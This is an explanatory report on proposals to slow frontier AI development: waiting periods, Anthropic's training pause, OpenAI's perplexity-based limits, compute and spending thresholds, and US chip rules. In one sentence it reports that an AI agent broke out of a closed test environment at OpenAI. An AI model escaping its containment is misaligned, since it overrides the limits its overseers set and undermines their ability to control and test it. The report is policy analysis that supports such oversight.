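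Suppose developers must wait for a time L before they use new software for research. If efficiency would grow exponentially at a rate g without the wait, it grows at a lower rate g′ with it, where

g′ = g × e^(−g′L)

A 60-day wait would lengthen the time efficiency takes to double from six months to 7.2 months, or from one month to two. A fixed wait therefore slows fast progress proportionally more than slow progress.

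### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress, arguing that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with AI's capabilities. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible US law. One of its five principles is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version as an experiment.

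In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) They explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not delay ASI that long.

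The AI Futures Project's own estimates, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), assume that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous to the rule.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
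| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The two sets of estimates use the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also says the figures for waiting periods are highly uncertain.

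Anthropic has already taken the step described in the first row. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off training its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and its security against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

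By Lifland's estimate, only about one-sixteenth of the six-week delay carries over to the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is probably small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so the postponed training run can use any better methods its staff find in the meantime. The delay may still do what Anthropic intended, because the security work comes before the next model exists. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company is also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety. That would slow capabilities research itself.

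Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its strongest models in September for a different reason: an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment. OpenAI said that stopping put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each deciding separately to slow down.

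### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits to what AI can do. The proposal starts from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure its errors by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its loss is ln 4 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens each time.

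OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

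Better software weakens a limit on training operations but not a limit on perplexity. If a new method reaches the same perplexity with a third of the operations, the perplexity limit still applies at the same point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis than computing alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

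Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes two problems that Anthropic raised. Companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and which brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods.

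A limit based only on perplexity would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as equals, despite a large difference in capability. Lorica reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. At the recent rate of about 12 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, that 22-point difference is equivalent to a roughly 70-fold increase.

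Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could also manipulate perplexity measurements. In their extreme example, a model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be highly capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might use subtler ones, such as changing how the model divides text into tokens.

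They also worry that while a limit holds, researchers will keep finding better methods that their companies cannot fully use. If software efficiency triples each year, a two-year limit would leave a ninefold gain unused. A company that broke the limit, or anyone who stole the methods, could quickly use that gain. They still support the proposal, because delay is useful in itself and later rules could fill the gaps.

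### Limits on research computing

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing that companies spend on improving AI. Under the compute bottleneck model, this could work even if companies had unlimited AI researchers. With ρ = −0.2, those researchers could speed up progress at most 32-fold. That maximum is proportional to the computing available for experiments, so halving the computing would lower it to 16-fold. More efficient software would let companies run more experiments within the same limit, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

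Such a rule needs a definition of research that improves AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would prevent the company from moving spare computing to safety research. They propose exceptions for some kinds of safety and product work, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

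California may be the first to try this. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a bill that legislators introduced on 8 December. From April 2027, it would limit the share of computing that the largest developers use for advanced AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The group advised one of the sponsors and supports the bill.

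### Whether delay is worth its price

Kaplan argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight as long as nobody is sure how to align it. Human control gives people a chance to notice a problem and stop development. If the limit on efficiency per operation is fixed, slowing down delays the gains from better computing but does not reduce what is eventually possible, whereas an unsafe system could destroy those gains altogether.

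But postponing development also postpones cures, and some people die before they arrive. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay does less harm where computing is not the main constraint. If a clinical trial takes eight years, discovering the drug two months later adds about 2% to the wait.

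Regulation can also have drawbacks beyond the delay it is meant to cause. Kahn (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules. Those industries are weak evidence about a technology that improves this fast, since a three-month queue matters much more in AI than in car manufacturing.

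Others accept that someone should slow AI down but don't trust the companies to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is leading the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead may welcome rules that keep its competitors behind it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that an earlier proposal from Anthropic was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Scientific American).

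### How much time a leader can spend

Control may also fail because competitors do not accept it. If a leading developer slows down and its rival does not, the leader can gain only as much time as its lead before the rival catches up. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and halves its speed. The rival catches up after 18 months, during which the leader makes nine months of progress, so the leader has delayed itself by nine months. If it had stopped completely, the rival would have caught up after nine months, and the delay would again have been nine months.

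Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a single company could delay development by a few months before a rival caught up, and the United States could delay it by about a year at most. This assumes the rival's pace stays the same, but a rival that copies the leader would slow down too, and one that hired the leader's frustrated researchers might speed up.

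Amodei regards a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, more than any lead over competitors can provide. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from Lifland's group that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

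This disagreement is urgent because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers sometime in 2027. They state that this forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A successful agreement to slow development would therefore make the forecast wrong, but it would not show that their model was flawed.

Supporters of an international agreement broadly agree on its requirements. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that the leading companies would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. It cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that such a pause would depend on both the United States and China joining. Nobody has yet shown that either government would accept inspections.

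### The chip rule of 19 November

A government can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals. Chinese companies had been renting advanced NVIDIA chips in data centres outside China, so they could use the chips without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that a US rule now requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November.

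*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The article relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot may keep some access.

Chip controls limit how many operations a rival can buy, but not how efficiently its software uses them. If software efficiency triples each year, a company that lost half its computing power could make up the loss in less than eight months. It would still be behind competitors that had kept their chips and made the same software progress. The controls also give the company a strong reason to look for software that needs fewer operations, and others may copy what it finds.

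### How rising efficiency weakens control

Chip controls and limits on large training runs work best when few organisations can afford enough computing. Greater efficiency makes the same capability affordable to more of them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the argument with two functions:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests, f_h converts it into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better software improves f_a. A given level of performance therefore costs less over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which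 applied them to training data.

In one example from Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone could afford $5, but by then large investors had moved on to better models. Dangerous capabilities will probably also appear first among the developers who spend the most, then spread to others. Pilz and colleagues want governments and companies to build defences before that spread happens.

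The time by which the largest investors lead could shrink as performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the largest investor can hardly do better than a student. If a task has a highest useful level of performance, further gains in efficiency help those behind more than the leader. Regulators who supervise only a few large companies then control less and less of what AI can do.

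### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Several laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much computing have a capability that worries regulators. If software efficiency triples each year, the same capability needs only 10²⁶/3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, operations three years later. The table also shows results for the low and high estimates of software progress, which are twofold and sixfold.

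| Years later | Twofold gain a year | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Better chips lower the price further. On H100 chips running at half speed, 10²⁶ operations cost about $40 million in chips and electricity. If operations per dollar also grow 1.49-fold a year, the same capability would cost about $450,000 three years later, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. The price would fall less if much of the software gain appears only in very large training runs, as some research suggests.

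A regulator cannot use a single threshold both to track a fixed capability and to supervise only the leading models. Tracking a fixed capability would require dividing the threshold by three each year, while supervising only the leading models would require multiplying it by about five, because their training computing grows that fast. After three years the two thresholds would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁸, more than three orders of magnitude apart.

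Existing laws that set thresholds for AI training computation mostly allow for revisions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. It requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

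Revising a threshold on training compute doesn't help when capability comes from something other than training. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many laws assume developers will keep improving AI through ever larger pretraining runs, while companies are turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. A training threshold doesn't count the operations a model performs in use.

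California's new bill, SB 27, relies mainly on a spending threshold. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that keeps spending that much would stay covered however efficient its software becomes. But at the rates above, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost about $11 million in three years if the whole cost fell as fast as training, and a developer that spent only that much would be exempt.

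Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. Restricting research could slow the efficiency gains that make the training threshold less effective. If software efficiency grew only 1.2-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would still take 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations three years later. Inspectors would find it harder to verify the limits on research than to count the chips in a data centre, because researchers can test many new methods on small models.
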